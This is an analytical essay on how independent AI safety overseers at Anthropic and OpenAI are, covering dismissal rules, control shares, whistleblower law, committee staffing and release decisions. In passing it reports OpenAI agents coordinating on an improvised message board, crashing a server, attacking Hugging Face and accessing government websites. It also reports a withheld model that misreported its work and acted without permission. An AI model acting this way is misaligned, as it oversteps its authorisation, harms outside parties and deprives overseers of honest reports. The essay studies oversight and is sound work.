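The power to dismiss a safety officer gives more control over the officer's decisions than the power to appoint one. Whoever makes the appointment has to guess how the officer will judge future models, while whoever can dismiss the officer can wait to see the decisions and act at any point during the job. American presidents choose Supreme Court justices but cannot dismiss them, and justices have often ruled against the presidents who chose them.

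A chief executive who can dismiss a safety officer may influence her decisions without ever dismissing her. Suppose he appoints a cautious scientist, accepts her first strict ruling and complains about the second. She may soften her third because he could dismiss her. The power of appointment matters more when he can find someone who already agrees with him, because then he doesn't need the threat of dismissal.

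Most employees in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, work at will. Their employer can dismiss them at any time, for any lawful reason or for none.

If an employer can dismiss a safety officer only for cause, it needs a reason such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and a strict safety decision is not such a reason. European data protection law similarly bars a company from dismissing its data protection officer for doing the job. A determined employer can still look for another reason, and may find one in the mistakes that anyone who makes dozens of hard judgements a year will have made.

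A company can also require its executives to get the board's consent before removing the officer, as European banking law requires for a bank's head of risk management. The board may still approve the removal, but the directors hear about the dispute while they can still act. The rule achieves little if the directors want the release as much as the executives do.

Protection from dismissal also makes it harder to remove an officer who is careless or too lenient. The board should therefore be able to dismiss the officer without waiting for the chief executive to propose it.

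A company can also sideline an officer without dismissing her, by moving her to other work or splitting up her team. Or it can leave the post empty after she goes, as OpenAI did with its head of preparedness for most of 2025. Because outsiders cannot tell a sensible reorganisation from a punitive one, a rule on dismissal should also cover any major loss of duties, staff or access to models. While the post is vacant, the company could give the officer's powers to a named outside director.

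### The rules for each role

| Role | Who appoints | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | No rule in the policy; presumably the chief executive or the board | No rule in the policy; presumably the same people |
| Members and chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | The chief executive or a designate | The chief executive or a designate can decline to renew a one-year term; no published protection during it |
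| OpenAI's head of preparedness | Management, judging by past appointments | No published rule; management has moved past holders |
| Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The nonprofit's board | No rule in the California memorandum; presumably the nonprofit's board |
| Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Fellow trustees can choose someone else when a one-year term ends |

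The RSO has the most power of the three staff roles because the RSO can block approval of a Risk Report. But the policy that grants this power does not stop the chief executive from replacing an RSO who uses it.

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Anthropic's trustees both serve for one year, at least under the rules Anthropic announced for its trust in 2023. A SAG member who opposes a release in the tenth month depends on the chief executive for renewal two months later, while a trustee in the same position depends on the other trustees, who have no financial stake in the release. Short terms do less harm to independence when colleagues decide on renewal, although a trustee who often disagrees with the others could still lose the seat.

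The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow powers keep the trust under Delaware law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. It is not one of the five voting trustees. The company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement if trustees break its terms, but not if trustees simply make an unpopular choice.

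### Anthropic's two controlling shares

At Anthropic, shareholders elect the directors, who oversee the chief executive, who manages the staff. Two special shares, which carry no right to profits, determine who controls the elections.

The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share has no expiry date. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the share gives the trustees no vote on other shareholder matters, and that under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management and strategy.

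The trustees therefore cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. To remove an RSO they thought too lenient, they would need directors who would press the chief executive to replace the RSO, and who would replace the chief executive if he refused. The directors they elect hold a majority only while the trustees keep those seats filled. At one point in 2026, after one of these directors had left, the others held three of the six occupied seats.

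The seven co-founders control the only Class F share through a company, Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Issuing more shares to the public does not dilute that 50.1%.

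The ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9% of voting rights, so the founders could outvote an investor who owned every Class A share. The prospectus warns that this structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the Class A votes. For example, if Class A shareholders favour a candidate by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% splits in the same proportion and the candidate wins with 60% of the total. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026), written by a deal lawyer, describes the founders' decision to let the public break their ties as unexpected. The rule will seldom matter while all seven founders vote, because seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but it would matter more with six.

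The Legal 500 found that Anthropic's first draft prospectus left control with the trust and that a later draft added the founders' Class F share. The share has no time limit, but it disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to The Standard. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause, so Anthropic's directors could become harder to dismiss when the founders lose control.

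### How others could overrule the trust

Long before the listing, critics questioned whether the trust could keep its power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. A later post about the charter of the time, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring on one point. It found that the company could not strip the Class T holder of power while that stock existed.

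Stockholders had their own ways to change the arrangement. One required 85% of the voting power, and another gave the founders' shares a special role, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated fact-check and therefore a weak source. These terms come from the charter before the listing.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes presumably come from Class E stock, which is for employees other than the founders. It carries no economic rights and lets them vote only on certain limited matters.

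The value of this check depends on how freely the staff would vote. They work for the founders, and most own shares that could lose value if the trust blocked a profitable plan. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees with valuable equity joined Microsoft and other investors in a campaign to bring him back, according to TIME. But many employees joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and they might refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. A secret ballot would make it easier for them to refuse.

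Suppose the trustees replaced two directors who had supported a risky release. The founders could threaten a vote to take away the trust's powers if they expected the staff to back them. The threat alone might make the trustees hesitate to replace anyone.

According to Lichtenberg, outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. They could still apply pressure by other means. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's directors in 2023, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers.

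Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone who doesn't support Anthropic's mission. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. However, the trustees could no longer dismiss them for neglecting this legal duty.

### A founder as safety officer

If Jared Kaplan is still the RSO, he is much harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, because his fortune does not depend on his salary and he has one of the seven votes on the founders' share. That vote doesn't cover staff posts, so Dario Amodei presumably has the formal power to appoint another RSO at any time. But Amodei's board seat is not one of the trust's, and four of the other founders, possibly including Kaplan, could vote Amodei out of it.

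Kaplan's security comes from his large stake in the company, worth billions of dollars, and from his long relationships with the people who run it. These may protect him from the chief executive, but they could also bias his rulings.

His position would also protect him if he were too lenient. The trustees could elect directors who wanted to replace him, but two of his co-founders are on the board, and the chief executive would have approved the same Risk Reports.

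This protection is personal to Kaplan and does not come with the post. If he handed the job to a salaried scientist with few shares, the new officer would have less reason to favour a release but much more reason to fear dismissal. Anthropic could give her some of his security by requiring the consent of the directors chosen by the trust for her removal or reassignment.

### OpenAI's committee and a stock-market listing

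The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI protects the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) better than it protects the committee's members. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to that authority, which includes the power to halt a release, but it need not do so before replacing a member. The memorandum named Zico Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but did not guarantee him a term.

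A board normally decides who sits on its committees. If a simple majority of the nonprofit's 11 directors is enough, six could remove Kolter or Paul Christiano from the SSC. All six could be directors of the company too, since nine of the 11 also sit on its board. Company directors could not take Kolter's place themselves, because the SSC's chair is not allowed to be one, but they could choose someone less strict.

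As long as the nonprofit holds a special class of stock, called Class N, its board has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call this power sole, so other shareholders might also have a right to remove directors, though the nonprofit would still choose the replacements.

These rights depend on the nonprofit holding the stock, so a public listing would not end them. The company would need the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares with a vote on directors, other than shares of the existing Class B. The SSC's right to approve safety decisions rests on a contract that the memorandum requires, and the memorandum does not mention a listing.

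The nonprofit's board could give up its special stock voluntarily. It must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a charter change that would remove its right to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to hire experts and go to court, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto. The state and OpenAI could also agree to end the memorandum.

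After a listing, OpenAI's directors would be more independent of management than Anthropic's are in one respect. The memorandum requires OpenAI's nominating committee to consist entirely of independent directors, while Anthropic's includes its president, Daniela Amodei.

Some critics think overseers like these already have too much protection. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Fried about guardians of a company's mission who are hard to remove. He argues that OpenAI's 2023 board harmed both investors and safety, since Altman is still in charge and many of the people most concerned about safety have left. He also thinks the restructuring has constrained the new directors no more than the old ones.

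Fried is right that a protected overseer can make a serious mistake, but legal protection did little to help the directors who dismissed Altman once the company's main investor and its workforce both opposed them. A stock market listing could add thousands of shareholders to such opposition. The SSC might face less opposition for delaying one model than the 2023 board faced for dismissing a popular chief executive.

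### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

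Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

The act protects people who report a danger, but it does not protect the safety officer's post or its powers. A court might not treat an officer's refusal to approve a model as a report unless she also explained the danger to her manager. A request for three more weeks of testing may be valuable, but it may not describe a specific and substantial danger. The act does not cover SSC members or Anthropic's trustees in those roles, because they are not employees. A company can also eliminate the officer's job if it closes her whole department for genuine business reasons.

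### An officer who refuses a release

Suppose a safety officer refuses on Monday to approve a model due for release on Friday. A late test suggests the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The chief executive believes the test is flawed.

If the person who approves models for release works at will and the company has no rule against it, her boss can replace her with someone who approves the model the next day. If she explained the danger to him in writing, she may have a good case under SB 53, but even if she wins, it might be a year later, long after the release.

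If he could dismiss her only for cause, he would have to identify misconduct, which he could hardly do by Friday. But if the rule covered only dismissal, he could move her to a research project on the same salary and give her powers to a deputy. If dismissing or reassigning her required the board's consent, he would have to call the directors, who could ask her about the test but might still side with him, perhaps rightly.

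At Anthropic, the release would need her approval if she were the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive could not overrule her, but the policy would not stop him from replacing her. He could then effectively make a two-person decision alone. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring the board to hear from both officers before a new one could approve a model the previous one had refused. A founder in the post would have less to fear and could probably hold out past Friday, unless his own stake in the release led him to approve it.

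OpenAI's chief executive could release the model without dismissing anyone, because the safety staff and the SAG only advise. The officer's best hope would be the SSC, which could halt the release if it learned of the test in time. The nonprofit's board could later replace the SSC members who voted to halt it, but the board would first have to hold a meeting, which Kolter and Christiano would attend.

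## Budget, staff and access to information

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but only if its members learn of a danger in time and understand the evidence, most of which comes from the company they oversee.

### How an independent committee can depend on the company

Suppose a developer's safety committee consists of five outside directors who own no shares and whom no executive can remove. On Monday they receive a 200-page safety report on a model due for release on Friday. Each director has another job and can spare five hours that week. At three minutes a page, the report takes ten hours to read, so each can read only half. If they divided it up, none of them would have read the whole report.

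The report's claim that the model gave novices no significant help with a laboratory task rests on a trial with 40 novices, half of whom used the model. Four of the 20 who used it completed the task, compared with one of the 20 who did not. The testers are right that the difference is not statistically significant, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. But the trial was too small to settle whether the model helps. If the model raised the success rate from 5% to 20%, the testers would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

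A director who reads only that sentence cannot know any of this. With the raw results and an analyst to explain them, she might ask for a larger trial, which would take several weeks, a laboratory and access to the unreleased model. If only the company can supply these, its executives effectively decide whether she gets an answer. They might refuse without wanting to hide anything, because everyone is busy in the week before a launch.

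| What a committee needs to contest a finding | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Analysts who answer only to the committee | The company's testers explain their own results |
| Raw results, including those of failed and unfinished tests | The directors see only what the authors of the summary thought important |
| The right to commission tests, with the computing power to run them | The directors can doubt a result but cannot check it |
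| Its own lawyer | The company's lawyer advises on whether the committee may delay the launch |
| Enough days before the launch | Any request for another test is also a request to postpone the release |

The committee also needs a budget that the chief executive cannot cut. Otherwise, its members might hesitate to pay for a test that the chief executive would resent.

### OpenAI's promise of resources

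OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. These include access to the company's advanced research, AI models and employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company and the nonprofit must set out the details in a services agreement, which the company cannot end without the nonprofit's written consent. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained similar terms.

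This right belongs to the nonprofit as a whole, and the paragraph that creates it does not mention the SSC. The *OpenAI Report Card* therefore goes too far in claiming that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. If the SSC asked for ten analysts and the company refused, the nonprofit's board would settle the dispute, and nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board.

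If the SSC borrowed an analyst from Mia Glaese's research and safety organisation, the analyst would probably still own OpenAI shares and expect to work for Glaese again. The SSC would therefore do better to hire its own analysts and use the services agreement to get them access to models, data and computing power.

The Foundation could easily pay for this. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten analysts on the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness would cost less than $6 million a year, or under 0.6% of that sum.

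### Part-time members and no known staff

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees by themselves. It called for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to have full-time staff and consulting experts. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI had also not published the services agreement, and the group rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with its promise of resources.

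OpenAI announced the people it hired to run the nonprofit's grantmaking but has never announced any oversight staff. This is some evidence that there were none, although the SSC could have unannounced help. The evidence is stronger for the first months after the restructuring, because SSC chair Zico Kolter confirmed in court in May 2026 that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, apparently in March. Until then, any full-time help for the committee must have come from the company or from outside contractors.

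The finding comes from lawyers who campaigned against the restructuring. One of them, Tyler Whitmer, made the same point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, warning that leaving the work to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". He co-wrote both of the group's reports, so the podcast is not independent confirmation.

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, quotes Kolter as saying that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from biological weapons to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. Kolter also directs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and Paul Christiano, who joined the committee after Not For Private Gain completed its review, has his government post. Both can recognise a weak experiment more quickly than most directors could, but neither has time to go through every test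 result.

OpenAI could answer the question about staff in its first annual report on progress towards its mission. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year but sets no exact date. The first year ended in late October 2026. OpenAI had not published a report by September and seems not to have published one since. The memorandum does not require the report to cover the SSC's resources, but Not For Private Gain has asked for specific figures on the committee's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, so that outsiders can track them from year to year.

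OpenAI has meanwhile brought in outsiders who could do some of an analyst's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors will work on site, under rules for handling conflicts of interest and resolving disputes. They would be most useful to the SSC if the committee received their findings at the same time as management and could choose some of the questions.

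### What Kolter can see

As the SSC's chair, Kolter can observe the company's board meetings and gets the information its directors regularly get. The memorandum also lets him attend the board's committee meetings and entitles him to anything else the board receives about AI safety and security. He can therefore hear why the company wants a release by a certain date and compare what executives tell the board with what they tell the SSC.

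The other four members can also attend the company's board meetings, three as directors and Christiano as an observer, so the committee is unlikely to miss anything the board knows. But Kolter's right to observe meetings gives him access only to information that somebody has shared with the board. He would not learn there about an odd test result that a team leader had decided was not worth reporting.

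According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the SSC had often asked for information or data before its final review of a model, and that some of these requests had delayed the model. This suggests that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. It is weaker evidence about the committee's access to raw results, since a director can ask only for data that he knows or suspects to exist.

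### What reached the committee in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board on 12 May 2026, about 60 days before they attacked Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

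Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the SSC about these events before the attack or, if so, what the committee did. OpenAI has disclosed only that the committee would oversee the investigation.

The remedy depends on whether the committee knew about the server crash. If nobody told the committee, OpenAI needs a rule on which incidents staff must report to it. If the committee knew and let the evaluations resume, its members may have lacked the time or help to see the danger, in which case more analysts would help. They may instead have misjudged the danger, which more analysts might not prevent.

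Analysts might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff saw some of the warning signs but misread them, and the company took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. But an analyst who worked for the SSC and had access to the logs would at least not have had to explain a delay to anyone who needed the evaluation results.

A reporting rule would have to be selective. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report that draws on AFP. Spending half an hour on each of 80 incidents would take the committee 40 hours, and many of them may have been minor. OpenAI could require staff to report, within a day, every case in which a model gains unauthorised access to the internet, and let the committee's own analysts sort through the rest.

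OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told AFP that the company had taken thorough and transparent steps to understand and correct its models' behaviour, and that the state's lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the main AI laboratories face. His reply addresses the allegations about the attack but not what the SSC knew. The lawsuit may eventually reveal that. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight", so the state's lawyers have a reason to ask for the committee's records.

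### What Anthropic's trustees and directors see

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about what its overseers receive. The table sets out the rules in its July 2026 policy.

| Information | Board | LTBT | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings on model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses | No rule | Yes | "Regularly" |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's goals for reducing risk | Yes | Yes | No date set |
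| Risk Report, the decision on it and colleagues' comments | Yes | Yes | Promptly after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve the report |
| Staff reports of possible breaches of the policy | Yes | No rule | Every quarter; promptly if Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk |

The colleagues' comments may be the most valuable item, because they let a trustee read an objection in the objector's own words. The chief executive and the RSO also see any comments from trusted outsiders before they decide, but the policy does not list those comments among the documents sent to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic may send them anyway, and it could make this a rule by adding a few words to the policy.

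Risk Reports appear only every three to six months, so between reports the trustees depend mainly on briefings. The policy does not specify how often briefings take place or who gives them. If the RSO gives them, the trustees hear about a model from one of the two people who will approve it. The trustees could also ask to hear from the testers without an executive present.

The LTBT's best tool is its right to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The trustees can choose whether the review is public or private. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. Anthropic also expects to spend some time answering their questions. The review gives trustees without technical training expert help from outside Anthropic's staff.

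But the trustees could wait 37 days for a review, or longer if Anthropic still has to find reviewers, because it can take a week for reviewers to receive the report and they then have 30 days to comment. By then the company may have released the model. The reviewers also judge the company's evidence, and the policy gives them no right to run their own tests. The trustees would benefit from having one or two analysts on call who could read the results in the first week and tell them whether a full review was worth requesting.

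Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for ensuring that the policy has enough resources. The policy sets no minimum for staff or computing power, and does not require the officer to tell the board when a team asked for more than it got. Directors and trustees may still notice a shortage indirectly, because each Risk Report must discuss any roadmap goals that Anthropic failed to meet. A quarterly list of what teams requested and received would be more direct. For example, if the testers asked for 12 more people and got 7, the directors could ask who made that decision and what the testers had to leave out.

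### Figures that would allow a comparison

The few available figures seem to come from the companies themselves and are hard to compare. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, or about 2% of its staff of roughly 5,300. That figure doesn't include the people who already worked on safety, and "safety projects" could include anything from securing computers to testing for biological risks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Monitoring would use a sixth of OpenAI's total computing (20 out of every 120 units) if that overhead applied to all of its work, and about 9% if it applied to only half.

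Developers could publish comparable numbers if they agreed on what to count. For example, they could report the number of full-time staff whose main job is to test models for the dangers in the company's framework, as a share of its research staff. They could also report the computing power used for those tests, as a share of the total used for research and training in the same year. Both figures would exclude work that mainly makes a product more pleasant or reliable.

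These shares would measure effort, but a company could spend generously on safety and still leave its overseers dependent on management. Two other numbers would be better measures of independence: how many days before the planned release the committee receives the full test results, and how many analysts answer only to the committee or the trust. A developer with 60 testers, ten of whom worked for its safety committee, would help its directors more in a dispute than one with 200 testers who all answered to the head of research.

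## What decisions on record show about independence in fact

A safety committee with ten analysts, a month to read the test results and members who own no shares could still approve whatever the chief executive wants. Independence in fact is a state of mind, so outsiders have to infer it from what people decide, and most decisions reveal little about it. A director who approves a release may have seen good evidence that the model was safe, or may have wanted to avoid an argument. An objection also shows little if management had already given up on the release, because the director risked nothing by objecting.

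The strongest evidence of independence would be a refusal that cost the company a lot, that management opposed, and that no regulator or scandal would have forced anyway. Adam D'Angelo, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), opposed management in the 2023 vote to dismiss Sam Altman, but that vote was about a chief executive, not a model. D'Angelo may have learned from Altman's quick return that he can oppose management and keep his position, or that he should not oppose it again.

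### Ten approvals in a row

How much a run of approvals reveals about a committee's independence depends on how often independent and captive committees object. Suppose, using invented figures, that an independent committee objects to 20% of the releases it reviews, and a captive one, which does what management wants, objects to 2%. The chance of approving ten releases in a row is then 0.8^10, or 0.107, for the independent committee and 0.98^10, or 0.817, for the captive one.

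Ten approvals are therefore about 7.6 times as likely from a captive committee as from an independent one. Someone who first thought the two kinds equally likely should now be 88% confident that the committee is captive. Someone who was 80% confident that it was independent should now think it 66% likely to be captive.

The result depends on the committee seeing the bad models. An independent committee would object to 20 of 100 planned releases. If staff withdraw or repair 18 of those 20 before the review, the committee sees 82 models, and only two of them deserve an objection. The probability that an independent committee approves ten in a row is then 0.78. For a captive committee that objects to one bad model in ten, it is 0.98. The ratio falls from 7.6 to about 1.25, so ten approvals in a row are hardly any evidence that a committee is captive.

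It could fall further, because staff have more reason to withdraw a weak model if they expect a strict committee. If they withdraw the 18 models only when the committee is independent, the two probabilities are 0.78 and 0.82, and an independent committee would have nearly the same record as a captive one.

OpenAI tries to find problems early. IT之家 reports that the company has introduced "safety cases", which require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. This is good practice, but it makes the SSC's approvals harder to interpret.

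The calculation also counts each review as a separate judgement by the committee. Successive models often have the same safeguards, so a committee that accepted them once will probably accept them again. If ten reviews represent only three separate judgements, the ratio is 1.8.

### Kolter's two delays

The best public evidence that the SSC ever objects comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. In November 2025 he told O'Brien that the committee could request a delay until OpenAI had taken certain precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee's requests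 for information had led to delays on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

Kolter's count of two formal requests is probably reliable, since he was under oath and would remember them. "No pushback" is more a matter of impression. OpenAI was a defendant, and showing that its nonprofit could restrain the business helped its case.

The lack of pushback also has two possible explanations. Management may respect the committee enough to accept a delay that hurts the business, or both delays may have been short or for models that were already late. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although the committee can require them. He may only have been polite, but if management agreed each time, nobody learned whether the committee would have insisted.

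Outsiders cannot match the SSC's two requests for a delay to particular models. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, days after reports that it would come out the following week. He did not know how long the extra safety work would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained that OpenAI could not withdraw such a model after release. The SSC may have requested this delay, or Altman may have decided on it without the committee.

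The larger gap is the number of reviews. With the same invented rates of 20% and 2%, two objections can favour either explanation.

| Reviews held | What exactly two objections suggest |
|---|---|
| 10 | Independence, by about 20 to 1 |
| 20 | Independence, by about 2.6 to 1 |
| 25 | Neither |
| 50 | Captivity, by about 170 to 1 |

All four totals are possible. The SSC became an independent board committee in September 2024 (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024), 20 months before Kolter testified. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing "major model releases". If there was a major release every two months and the committee reviewed each one, it held ten reviews in those 20 months.

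But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber in about two months of autumn 2026. If all five counted as major and the company had kept up that pace since 2024, the total would be about 50. It probably released models more slowly at first, so the true number may be somewhere in between, where the evidence is weakest.

Counting the informal delays would strengthen the case that the committee is independent, because "many other times" implies an objection rate well above 2%. But a request for data is a mild step that a captive committee might also take if its chair were a curious professor, and a three-day wait for a missing test result could count as a delay.

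### Who decided on Astra

OpenAI's most consequential recent safety decisions were about the Astra models or matters related to them. The table lists who publicly announced or explained each decision, which may not be who made it.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slow work on Astra until its safeguards are ready | The company |
| 18 August | Disclose a two-week training pause and keep the largest planned run on hold | The company; chief scientist Jakub Pachocki |
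| 28 August | Restart the largest run | Company officials, four days later |
| 1 September | Rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity | Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain |
| September | Release GPT-6 Astra | The company; Altman |
| Late September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain |

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Its framework then required it to slow development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That requirement depended on someone's judgement of the evidence, and a lenient assessor could have called the evidence inconclusive and let development continue at the same pace.

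The pause was also costly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards but gives no figures. Pachocki explained that the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

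These decisions are fair evidence that OpenAI's management will accept a delay, at least under pressure. The company had admitted in July that its models broke into Hugging Face, and a second attack would have been disastrous for its business, so managers with purely commercial motives might have paused as well.

They are much weaker evidence about the SSC. OpenAI's post on the pause describes it as the company's own decision and does not mention the committee. *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, Business Standard's report on the press call about Astra's rating, quotes Glaese and Jain, who both work for the company. Under OpenAI's framework the SSC oversees such decisions, so it may have pressed for the pause, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards. Its role in clearing GPT-6 Astra is equally unclear.

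The restart on 28 August might reveal more about the SSC's independence than the pause does. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company about seven weeks earlier, and the SSC was supposed to be overseeing the investigation. An independent committee would surely have wanted proof that the new controls worked before the largest run began. If the SSC asked for that proof and got it, its agreement was a serious decision, but if management restarted the run without asking the committee, it had no chance to show its independence.

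### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to a refusal that involved a sacrifice. OpenAI had planned to release the model within days or weeks, and it was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site relaying the Wall Street Journal. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether a model does what people want. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

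The timing was awkward because OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. OpenAI lost an upgrade but still had other models to sell. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson promised more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October.

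Commercial and safety interests also overlapped. Businesses do not want an agent that misreports its work or uses outside services without permission. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites, and the heads of the leading developers were about to meet President Trump. A cautious head of product might also have held the model back that week.

We also don't know who decided. CBS News attributes the choice to the company and names no committee. If Jain blocked the model while Altman wanted to release it, this would be the best evidence so far that a safety officer at OpenAI can prevail. If Altman made the decision and Jain explained it, the case would show only that management sometimes chooses caution. If the company withdrew the model before the SSC reviewed it, the committee's record would contain no objection to a model that OpenAI considered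 unfit for release.

### Anthropic's rulings and delays

The best-known delays at Anthropic came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who held back the first Claude in 2022 and announced the six-week delay to the next model in November 2026. The 2022 decision turned out to be very expensive, but nobody knew at the time how popular chatbots would become, so it is weaker evidence that he would accept a known cost. In 2026 he had a much better idea of how much a six-week delay would cost.

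Neither case tests whether anyone at Anthropic can overrule Amodei. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could have caused the 2026 delay by refusing to approve a plan, after which Amodei announced the result as his own. Amodei could equally have proposed the delay to an RSO who was willing to proceed without it, and the announcement would look much the same.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were offering some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others, but that neither was stopping. Such reports do not show whether any of Anthropic's slower releases began with an objection from the RSO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The RSO may have objected often in private. The trustees have had fewer chances to object because they seldom have a vote, so their silence about a release is weak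 evidence that they are not independent of the company.

Anthropic's August ruling on automated research is a slightly better test of independence, because METR also judged the evidence and was less sure than Anthropic that the models were below the threshold. We would expect roughly this from a conflicted judge, but an impartial judge could easily have made one lenient ruling on a close question too.

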